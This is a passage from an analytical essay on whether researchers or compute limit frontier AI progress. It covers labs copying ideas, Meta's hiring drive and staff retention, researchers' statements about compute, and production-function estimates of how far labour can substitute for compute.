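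A new idea is also less valuable to its inventor's employer if competitors can copy it quickly. Epoch AI gives two examples. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a major scientific advance, but a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite having little public information to work from. After OpenAI released o1, several other labs built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

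In both cases, competitors learned something just from seeing that the idea worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once someone had shown it was possible. Once a lab knows that a line of research can work, it can justify putting many people on it.

Copying still takes time and compute. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it, while the inventors moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so they clearly still have to find out what works, despite what is publicly known. Larger labs can also copy ideas from smaller ones. DeepSeek, with far less compute than the American labs, invented a more compact way to store a model's working memory and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

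Even a short lead can justify very high pay. Suppose an idea makes a lab's $10 billion a year of research compute 20% more productive, and competitors catch up after six months. The idea is still worth $1 billion to the lab. Google DeepMind seems to value leads of about this length. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a six-month embargo that the lab placed on some commercially sensitive papers. The policy may have made it harder for DeepMind to attract and keep researchers. Some had joined to do open-ended science, and Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the movement of technical staff, found that DeepMind's recruitment weakened around the time it tightened the rules.

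Fast copying between labs matters more to the question of what limits AI progress as a whole. A recruit who brings a competitor's training recipe helps one lab catch up but may not advance the frontier, except when the two labs have different good recipes and the recruit can combine the best of both. A new idea advances the frontier for every lab within about a year, as others copy it. A lab could therefore rationally pay the same for a recipe as for a new idea, although the idea adds much more to overall progress.

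### What Meta got for its money

In 2025 Meta had plenty of chips but had fallen behind with its Llama 4 models. It then spent heavily to hire people from more successful labs. This is close to a test of what talent adds when compute is abundant.

*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 scientists and engineers Meta had hired from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. Ten came from OpenAI, among them Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, and Lucas Beyer, who helped adapt the Transformer to images. Meta also invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, to bring in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. The other leaders of Meta's new group included Daniel Gross, who had run Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

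The group spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods and released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The table uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests of AI models into one score. The April rankings come from *Life After Llama*, the September rankings from *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026), and the October rankings from *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026).

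| Release | Model | Position on the index at release |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Fourth |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 |

Rankings at release overstate a model's lasting position, because competitors release new models every few weeks. The September result was for a version available only to Meta's partners. The first Muse Spark was also weaker at practical work than its overall rank suggests. The Decoder reports that it scored 1,427 on a test of professional tasks, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4. Still, Meta went from well behind the frontier to close to it in about a year.

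Meta's smaller models have also done well. In October the company released Muse Spark Open, a model anyone can download. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the best American model of that kind. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task. The two models cost the same per token of input and output, so Muse Ember's advantage probably comes mostly from using fewer tokens per task.

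Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* that its new methods match its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. For reaching that level of performance, the new methods would help as much as having ten times as many chips. But the figure is Meta's own, and Maverick was not a strong baseline. Methods also improved across the industry in the year between the two models, and some of those improvements were public, so Meta's existing staff would have achieved part of the gain without any famous recruits.

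Meta's compute also grew. Wheatley puts its spending on catching up, including data centres, in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The recovery is therefore good evidence that chips had not been enough, but not that people alone caused it.

The recruits' experience seems to explain Meta's progress a little better than their inventiveness does. Meta caught up quickly and then stayed close to its competitors without a clear lead, as we would expect if its recruits had brought the best existing methods with them. However, several of the recruits are known for inventions as well as experience. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta disclosed few details of how it trained the first Muse Spark, so outsiders might not know if the recruits had found a new training method.

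### Who stayed and who left

Andrew Tulloch, the best known of Meta's recruits, left in September 2026 after about a year. He delayed leaving until Meta had launched its Muse assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Jiahui Yu, whom Meta hired from OpenAI in 2025, has also left, and Axios reports that several other prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI.

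*曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), says that Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023. Two years later, Meta was ready to pay up to $1.5 billion to get Tulloch back. Tulloch's natural ability probably changed little in that time, so either Meta had underrated it, the price of such ability had risen sharply, or Meta wanted what Tulloch had learned elsewhere. The terms of Tulloch's eventual return are not public.

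Despite these departures, Meta may not have wasted its money if it wanted to learn how to train large models, since a year may have been long enough for that. But it has lost most of what it hoped for if it wanted the researchers to keep producing new ideas.

Huxiu reports that an Anthropic co-founder publicly refused to match Meta's pay. Matching a single offer can be expensive, because colleagues of similar ability will expect the same. If a lab with 200 comparable researchers matches a $20 million-a-year offer to one of them, paying them all the same would cost $4 billion a year. Anthropic's share-sale filing, quoted by Gerut (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, states that each co-founder receives equal compensation. The filing does not describe such a rule for researchers.

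Two sets of figures suggest that Anthropic retained its staff better than Meta did. The venture capital firm SignalFire measured how many of the employees each company had hired over two years were still there. Fortune (2025) reported those figures before most of Meta's hiring drive. Nolan gives Zeki's count of how many research and engineering staff each lab hired for every one who left.

| Lab | Still employed, of those hired over two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
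|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The number of hires per departure is not a measure of loyalty, because a lab that is growing fast will have a high ratio even if many people leave. We can correct for growth with

departures as a share of starting staff = growth rate ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

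Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI. With these growth rates, the formula gives yearly departures of about 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These departure rates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 while the ratios are for 2025, but they suggest that growth does not explain all of Anthropic's advantage.

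A third source is less favourable to both Meta and Anthropic. According to Huxiu, People in AI analysed LinkedIn profiles and found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785. Zeki's figure of three hires per departure covers an earlier period and includes engineers, so Meta may have gained engineers while losing scientists. Meta also cut several hundred AI jobs in October 2025, so not all the departures were voluntary.

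People in AI found that the number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150% in a year and that nearly three quarters of them had joined within that year. If Anthropic started with 100 researchers and ended with 250, only about 70 of the 250 were there at the start, so about 30 of the original 100 had left or changed job title. That is far more than Zeki's figures imply. Keyword searches of LinkedIn can easily miscount people whose title is "member of technical staff", so the safest conclusion is that Anthropic grew very fast and that outsiders do not know exactly how many people it lost.

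Good retention at Anthropic does not show that its researchers were indifferent to money. The value of its shares rose steeply, so anyone who left early gave up shares that might soon be worth far more. This is partly why Anthropic could refuse to match Meta's offers. Axios reports that some researchers join Anthropic or OpenAI because they want shares before a stock market listing, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about people joining for the money.

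Low turnover may also help a lab if knowledge is spread across a team. One person may remember why an experiment failed, and another how the data was prepared. Axios notes that departures disrupt the trust and institutional knowledge that research depends on. Anthropic's models ranked above Meta's best in both September and October, which is consistent with a benefit from low turnover, though Anthropic also started from a stronger position.

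### How the predictions compare with the record

| | If labs pay mainly for experience | If labs pay mainly for inventiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a recruit | Falls as the new employer learns the recipe and methods change | Lasts for many years and across employers |
| Pay | Veterans of leading labs earn far more than brilliant newcomers | Original newcomers earn nearly as much as veterans |
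| New labs | Veterans with enough money for chips soon approach the frontier | Some new labs make important advances with much less compute |

Well-known researchers have stayed in demand for longer than they would if employers only wanted the secrets they knew. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and then joined Meta in August. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, another co-founder, has also returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines. OpenAI did not need to buy back its own recipes, so it must have wanted something else, such as their skill, what they had learned since, or the assurance that they would not join a competitor. Shazeer was still in demand nine years after the Transformer paper, when he left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. But all three had kept working on large models, so we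 cannot tell how much they would have been worth without recent experience.

Huxiu's explanation for high pay is closer to the experience view. It calls the extra pay a "bottleneck premium" (瓶颈溢价) that belongs to a position rather than to the person who holds it. When the hardest problem in the field changes, the premium moves to those who can solve the next one. Axios found that some researchers expect their expertise to command high pay for only a limited time, because AI systems may take over more of the work.

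Pay mostly suggests that employers value experience more than promise. In China, a few years at DeepSeek raise a researcher's pay far above that of even the most sought-after graduates, while graduates with good papers struggle to find work. Yet pay for promising researchers with little experience has also risen. Two years ago doctoral interns earned about 10,000 yuan a month on average, according to Wallstreetcn, and those in the most important areas at the largest companies can now earn about 5,000 yuan a day. The comparison overstates the increase because the earlier figure is an average and the later one covers only a select group. But no intern has led a large training run, so these companies must also be paying for ability that they hope will develop.

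The new labs suggest that experienced people need a great deal of compute to use what they know. Thinking Machines had several OpenAI veterans and raised about $2 billion in its first funding round, yet its flagship product in spring 2026 was Tinker, a service for customising existing models. By then Meta had hired five members of Thinking Machines' founding team, as Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026) reported. Anthropic spent more than four times what Thinking Machines had raised in that round on compute in the first half of 2026. Meta, by contrast, already had the chips, and it reached the frontier once it had hired experienced people. This comparison covers only two companies, and many other differences between them could explain the result, including the departures from Thinking Machines.

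Investors are now funding a purer test of inventiveness. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion, according to Nolan. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop. Ineffable's $1.1 billion would cover about ten days of compute at the rate Anthropic was paying in the third quarter of 2026, so the company has little chance of winning by scale. If it still finds a method that the richest labs have to copy, inventiveness will look much more important than Meta's recovery suggests.

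## What researchers and lab leaders say about compute

Statements from people who train large models are more direct evidence of what slows them down than pay or careers are. Most of these people want more compute, but that is weak evidence that compute is the bottleneck, because a lab can use more of anything helpful. Suppose lab A would progress 60% faster with twice the compute and 20% faster with twice the staff, and the figures are reversed at lab B. Researchers at both labs would truthfully ask for more chips, although only lab A would gain more from doubling compute than from doubling staff. A claim about the bottleneck therefore has to compare the effects of two such changes, and a claim about the bottleneck per dollar also has to compare their costs.

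Many well-known remarks about compute don't compare it with talent. According to Frontier Voices' *Compute*, a digest of comments by lab leaders, Sam Altman told an Indian audience in February 2026 that giving every person on Earth a thousand chips would take 8 trillion of them. He was talking about how much AI people might use, not about research. The labs that told Albergotti in April that they had bought too little compute were also partly talking about customer demand, which had grown faster than they expected.

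### Guesses about much more or much less compute

In March 2024 Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Gemini at Google DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Gemini programme might go five times as fast with ten times the compute. If progress depends on compute raised to a fixed power, as in a Cobb-Douglas function, that power is about 0.7, because 10^0.7 is about 5. This is well above the 0.45 in Tadepalli's model and close to the 0.66 that Anthropic's spending implies under the simplest assumptions. His estimate was an off-the-cuff guess about one company, and he did not give a matching figure for ten times the staff.

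In September 2026 the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who helped create o1, the more extreme question of how much progress would slow if OpenAI had a hundredth of its compute but employed the smartest people in the world (*Noam Brown*, Patel, 2026). 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that Brown expected a clear slowdown, but not a hundredfold one.

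The next table shows how much a lab would slow down with the same staff but a hundredth of its compute, for different values of the power.

| Power on compute | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times |
| 0.45 | 8 times |
| 0.66 | 21 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times |
| 1 | 100 times |

Brown's answer fits every row except the last. It could fit that one too, because Patel's question changed the staff as well as the compute, and better people would make up for some of the missing chips. We can therefore learn very little from the answer about whether talent or compute matters more. The summary also gives a figure of three times, but this seems to be Brown's idea of how much AI might speed up research, not how much losing compute would slow it. He thought a threefold speed-up would already be enormous and did not rule out 50% or tenfold.

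### Labs that cannot buy enough chips

Chinese lab leaders say more firmly that compute limits them, because export controls stop them from buying the chips they want. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌) in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In the same interview, he said that Chinese innovation as a whole lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, rather than capital.

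In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI devoted a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while Lin's team used most of its compute to meet customers' needs. Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at no more than 20%.

Spending figures support these complaints. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts China's share of new compute below 10% but adds that Chinese labs need less.

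Neither Liang nor Lin compared the value of more chips with that of more staff, but the Chinese job market gives some idea of what more staff would add. If Wei Xiaokang is right that China has more top foundation-model researchers than its labs can use, hiring more of them would add little until the labs had more chips. This may not apply to American labs, which can buy far more compute.

### Experiments that have to wait for one another

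Brown puts more weight on time than on chips or people. When Patel asked whether AI might make research a hundred times faster overnight, Brown thought it would not. He explained, as translated by 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*, that experiments take time, that some cannot start until a new model or an earlier result is ready, and that a lab needs enough chips to run them.

If a project needs eight three-week experiments, and the design of each depends on the previous result, the project takes 24 weeks. Ten times as many researchers would not shorten it unless one of them saw that a step was unnecessary. A researcher with good enough taste to skip two steps would save six weeks. Twice as many chips might cut each experiment to two weeks, saving eight weeks in total.

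A lab with spare chips could also start the next experiment before the last one finishes. If each experiment has only two possible outcomes, the lab can run one alongside both possible versions of the next. It would then run three experiments for every two it needs, and finish in 12 weeks instead of 24. Doing three steps at once would take seven experiments for every three it needs, so the extra compute needed rises quickly as the lab tries to save more time. This approach also fails when the next experiment needs the model that the last one produced, so extra compute can reduce the time limit but not remove it.

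Brown had made this argument before he spoke to Patel. Notes to a June 2025 interview, Web Directions' *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, list the hours, days or weeks that experiments take as a bottleneck in AI research. A year later, he used a similar argument against a sudden intelligence explosion, according to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*.

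Progress can be fast in mathematics, where research does not have to wait for experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with 10,000 AI agents that worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens. Patel estimated that a person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to produce as much. Brown attributed less than 10% of the success to the use of many agents and said the main reason was a very strong general model. He had expected such a problem to remain unsolved until about 2028, so even a leading researcher can badly misjudge the pace of progress.

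Brown's figures for smaller groups suggest that AI researchers also make one another less efficient as more are added. On some tasks, four agents finish twice as fast as one, at twice the cost. A lab could accept that inefficiency and add agents if a problem required only reasoning, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, but agents in a machine learning project would still have to wait for their experiments.

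### Ideas and judgement

Researchers who expect compute to become plentiful tend to worry about other obstacles. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three people who build models to imagine that superintelligence still did not exist in 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason.

John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to poor judgement in AI models. Schulman said a model may write far more code than a person, but "it doesn't make you 100X more productive", because research stalls wherever the model is weak or cannot check its own work. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer at Zyphra, which develops open models, suggested that AI might master every test people set it and still do badly in the real world, though he thought this unlikely. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training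 at Baseten, wondered how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. O'Neill compared AI to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That growth depended on many separate inventions, and AI may likewise need inventions that current models cannot produce.

None of them chose a shortage of chips, but Patel had asked about the next ten years, in which labs expect to add a great deal of compute. Their answers are therefore better evidence of which problems more compute would leave unsolved than of whether compute limits progress now.

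O'Neill also separated research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill's example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text. More chips would have helped DeepMind train better game players, but would not have led it to switch to text. But Radford's idea became important only because OpenAI then spent heavily on compute to scale it up.

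According to Schulman, post-training teams are large because someone has to decide how a model should behave in a great many situations. A lab with plenty of brilliant scientists could still be short of people to do this work.

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has made the best-known argument that what limits progress changes over time. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when labs could rely on larger models and more data. He thought the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", and doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom, needed only two chips, and the first Transformer no more than 64.

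Those examples understate how much compute discovery took, because they include only the experiments that succeeded. Many other ideas from the same years used compute and led nowhere, and a lab cannot know beforehand which idea will matter as much as the Transformer. Sutskever accepts that research needs a lot of compute, but thinks a lab does not need the most compute in the world to test whether an idea is right. This is a narrower claim than people sometimes attribute to him.

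Sutskever expected existing methods to improve for a while and then level off. Progress has since sped up, at least at Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which fits Sutskever's view that scale alone is not enough. But METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance, which also runs on chips, and Anthropic has much more compute than Sutskever's company. The acceleration therefore does not show that a lab with good ideas can do without a large cluster.

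AI tools could also shift the limit back towards compute. Lambert (2026), who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *Lossy self-improvement* that coding assistants have made the hard engineering problems of large-scale training much easier to approach. Lambert also sees two or three labs pulling ahead because they have the best models and the resources to build the next ones. If AI makes engineering skill less scarce, a lab's advantage will depend more on its chips and on whatever parts of research taste AI still lacks.

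### Interviews and surveys

Podcast remarks depend on who the guest was and what the host asked. Interviews that use the same questions for everyone are easier to compare, but few have covered compute and staff together.

In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about automating their work. They expected most of the automation over the following five years to be in engineering, especially coding and debugging, but disagreed widely about how fast it would happen. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because AI tools have improved so much since then, and eight people are too few to represent the field.

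In a more recent survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. The survey had no question about what the same people could have done with more compute or more colleagues.

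Labs' internal surveys have similar problems. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence. The same objections would apply to a survey asking 16 researchers to guess what would happen if their lab lost half its chips.

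METR's later assessment of Anthropic drew on much better information. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined data on training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That doesn't mean neither input is scarce, because progress can keep accelerating even if 1% more compute would contribute more than 1% more staff would, or the reverse. METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other labs' models.

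Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part of the assessment most relevant here. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since a competitor that knew which input was limiting Anthropic would have a better idea of what to buy.

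Researchers' use of AI tools may be more reliable evidence than their statements. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), JS Denain of Epoch AI discusses OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long. Denain takes it as some evidence that researchers find the tool valuable, but warns that they may have just switched to Codex from ChatGPT. They also do not pay for it themselves. Rising use therefore shows that AI labour is useful to them, but not that it is worth more than other uses OpenAI could make of the same chips.

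### Compute as part of a job offer

The job offers researchers accept reveal more about their priorities than their stated wishes do. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote publicly that Meta's new group would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". He also told The Information that recruits asked for chips. Both statements suggest that the people Meta wanted cared about compute as well as money.

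A lab can raise its compute per researcher by keeping its team small. Suppose one lab has 2,000 researchers and $10 billion a year of research compute, or $5 million per researcher. Another has 70 researchers and $3.5 billion a year, or $50 million per researcher. A researcher who moves from the larger lab to the smaller one gets ten times as much compute, even though the smaller lab has only about a third as much in total. Meta could therefore keep Zuckerberg's promise with less research compute than its competitors.

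The same recruits wanted more compute and fewer people reporting to them, which comes closer than most testimony to a comparison between compute and staff. For a top researcher at Meta, another assistant may be worth less than another thousand chips. However, people who dislike managing may still want help from strong colleagues who don't report to them. AI agents can also now do some of the work a junior assistant used to do.

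Suppose a researcher turns down $15 million a year to accept $10 million at a lab that offers $50 million more in compute. The researcher must value the extra compute at $5 million or more, which is at least a tenth of its cost. The lab could value it much more, because it would keep most of the profit from a discovery, while the researcher would mainly get a better reputation and some stock. Or the lab could value the compute at less than it costs and offer it only to win the recruit. The choice shows that compute matters to researchers, but not how much compute adds to progress.

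### What speakers stand to gain

Most people who talk about compute have something to gain from what listeners believe. A lab seeking money for data centres benefits if investors think compute decides the race, while a start-up with few chips benefits if investors and recruits think ideas do. Sutskever and Schulman both work at companies with far less compute than OpenAI, and both emphasise things that money cannot buy. Sequoia Capital, which published Cahn's argument that talent is the bottleneck, has invested in Sutskever's company.

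Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses Anthropic's claims about AI improving AI alongside its plan to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors would pay more for a company whose models were speeding up its own research. Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that this threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as before, with AI doing research plausibly part of the cause, not just growth in compute or other inputs. The claim deserves more trust than a podcast remark because a company can be sued over misleading statements in such a filing. But companies also tend to list every possible risk in their filings to protect themselves from the same lawsuits.

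Export controls also affect what people say about chips. A Chinese executive who complains of a shortage may hope for help from Beijing, or may be preparing investors for slower progress. But the complaint also suggests that the controls work, which helps Americans who want to keep them and gives other executives a reason to play the shortage down. American labs that support the controls have an interest in describing compute as decisive.

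We can give extra weight to people who speak against their interests, although having a motive to say something does not make it false. Lin's low estimate of China's chances did not make Alibaba look good. Brown works for a company that is spending tens of billions of dollars on chips, yet he mainly warned that some experiments have to wait no matter how much compute a lab has.

### One researcher and the whole field

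Even an honest and well-informed researcher may describe a limit that does not apply to the whole lab. An unnamed reader of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argued that research teams always queue enough experiments to keep their chips busy. If so, a new researcher would speed up progress only by having better ideas than the average colleague. We cannot check this reader's experience, but the argument is useful because it connects hiring to the shortage of chips.

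Suppose a lab can run ten experiments a month, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, with an average of 5.5. A new researcher proposes an experiment worth 4. If managers drop the weakest experiment to make room, the lab gains 3, even though the new idea is below average. If they instead replace an average experiment, perhaps because every researcher gets an equal share of compute, the lab loses 1.5. So adding researchers can hurt a lab that divides its compute equally, but a lab that chooses its experiments well can benefit from many more people. In either case, the colleague whose experiment was dropped would complain about a lack of compute.

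The limit on one lab can also differ from the limit on the field. When a researcher moves to get more chips, as Andrew Dai did, their work may speed up, but the total number of chips stays the same. Dylan Patel said that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company could relieve its own shortage by outbidding the other, but the two together would have no more compute.

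Secrecy worsens the field's compute shortage because labs repeat each other's failed experiments. If five labs each spend $100 million on compute to discover that the same method fails, researchers at all five would correctly report that they needed more compute. But if the first lab had published its result, the other four could have used their combined $400 million of compute for other experiments.

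## Estimates of how far researchers can replace compute

A lab's accounts show what it spends on researchers and compute, but not how well one could replace the other. Economists can try to infer this from how the mix of the two changed as chips became cheaper and researchers more expensive. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the most direct attempt in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers from the same data. The answer depends on whether research needs a certain amount of compute or a certain number of experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

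### The production function

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function, allows other values:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is research compute and L is research labour, each measured relative to its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The number a, between 0 and 1, then measures how strongly compute now affects the pace of progress. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute speeds up progress by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour.

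The last symbol, ρ (rho), determines how easily one input replaces the other, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if ρ is negative, which makes σ less than 1, and substitutes if ρ is positive. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

If a is 0.5, ρ is −1, and a lab gets ten times the labour with the same compute, the compute term stays at 0.5 and the labour term falls from 0.5 to 0.05 (0.5 × 10⁻¹). They add up to 0.55, and raising that to the power of −1 gives 1.8, so progress is 1.8 times as fast. Unlimited labour would shrink the labour term to 0, leaving a sum of 0.5, so progress could be at most twice as fast. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ.

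| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The rows give similar results for small changes and very different results for large ones. A lab that doubled its staff would speed up by 40% if ρ were −0.2 and by 41% if it were 0. Nobody could measure that difference, yet progress is limited to 32 times its present pace if ρ is −0.2 and has no limit if ρ is 0.

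The limit also depends on a. Anthropic's spending implies that a is 0.66 under the simplest assumptions. With that value and a ρ of −0.2, unlimited labour makes progress 8 times as fast instead of 32. If a is 0.45, as Tadepalli has it, progress is 54 times as fast.

### Wages as data

Researchers' pay enters the calculation because a cost-conscious lab compares the price of a researcher with the price of compute. If it chooses the cheapest mix for the amount of research it wants, the production function implies

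ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where w is the cost of a researcher, r is the price of a unit of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. The equation relates compute per researcher to the relative price of the two inputs. If compute halves in price while wages stay the same, the lab raises its compute per researcher by 41% when σ is 0.5, doubles it when σ is 1, and quadruples it when σ is 2. Because each unit now costs half as much, spending on compute relative to staff falls by 29% in the first case, stays the same in the second and doubles in the third. So if compute takes a growing share of the budget as it gets cheaper, the inputs look like substitutes.

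Suppose a lab grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 over ten years. The cost of a researcher rises from $500,000 to $1 million, the price of compute falls by 90%, and research compute grows 1,000-fold. Compute per researcher therefore grows 100-fold, and the cost of a researcher rises 20-fold relative to the price of compute. If nothing else changes, σ is ln(100)/ln(20), or about 1.5.

This estimate is valid only if w is the price of research labour, and under several of the explanations for high pay, it isn't. For example, if half of the final $1 million is payment for competitors' secrets, the price of research labour has stayed at $500,000, the relative price has risen only 10-fold, and the true σ is 2.

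Stock pay can distort the estimate of σ in either direction. If the $1 million leaves out another $1 million in shares, the relative price has risen 40-fold and σ is about 1.2. But if the figure includes gains in the share price after the grant, it overstates what the lab agreed to pay, and σ is higher than estimated.

The superstar effect causes a different problem because higher pay leads labs to use more compute, but large compute budgets also raise pay. Suppose chip prices and ordinary researchers' pay stay the same while a lab's compute per researcher grows tenfold for some other reason, such as a new line of research. If higher pay for the lab's stars doubles its average pay, the equation gives a σ of 3.3. That value suggests very easy substitution, even though the lab has not responded to any change in price.

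A pay premium distorts the estimates if its percentage grows or shrinks over time, as it probably did in 2025. A premium that stays at the same percentage every year only changes the constant.

### Four labs and two answers

Whitfill, then at MIT, and Wu, at Yale, collected yearly data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They had only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and had to estimate many of the numbers.

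Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a company database, and include salespeople and managers as well as researchers. They calculated average pay by dividing total staff costs by headcount, using DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. They filled the gaps with salaries from job advertisements, visa filings, news reports and websites such as Glassdoor, and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay. Anthropic's recent accounts suggest that 40% is reasonable, since everything except stock made up 37% of its staff costs in the third quarter of 2026. An error in this figure would matter only if the true share had changed over the years.

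For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each lab had probably been using, converted into operations per dollar.

Whitfill and Wu's weakest measure is research compute. They estimated it as a third of the compute each lab used to train its known models in a given year. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that fraction to every lab in every year. This is very different from Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training.

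Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ in two ways. The first uses research compute as K, and the second uses the number of experiments the lab could run at the size of its largest training runs. They repeated both estimates with parts of the data left out or calculated differently.

| Data | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
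| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

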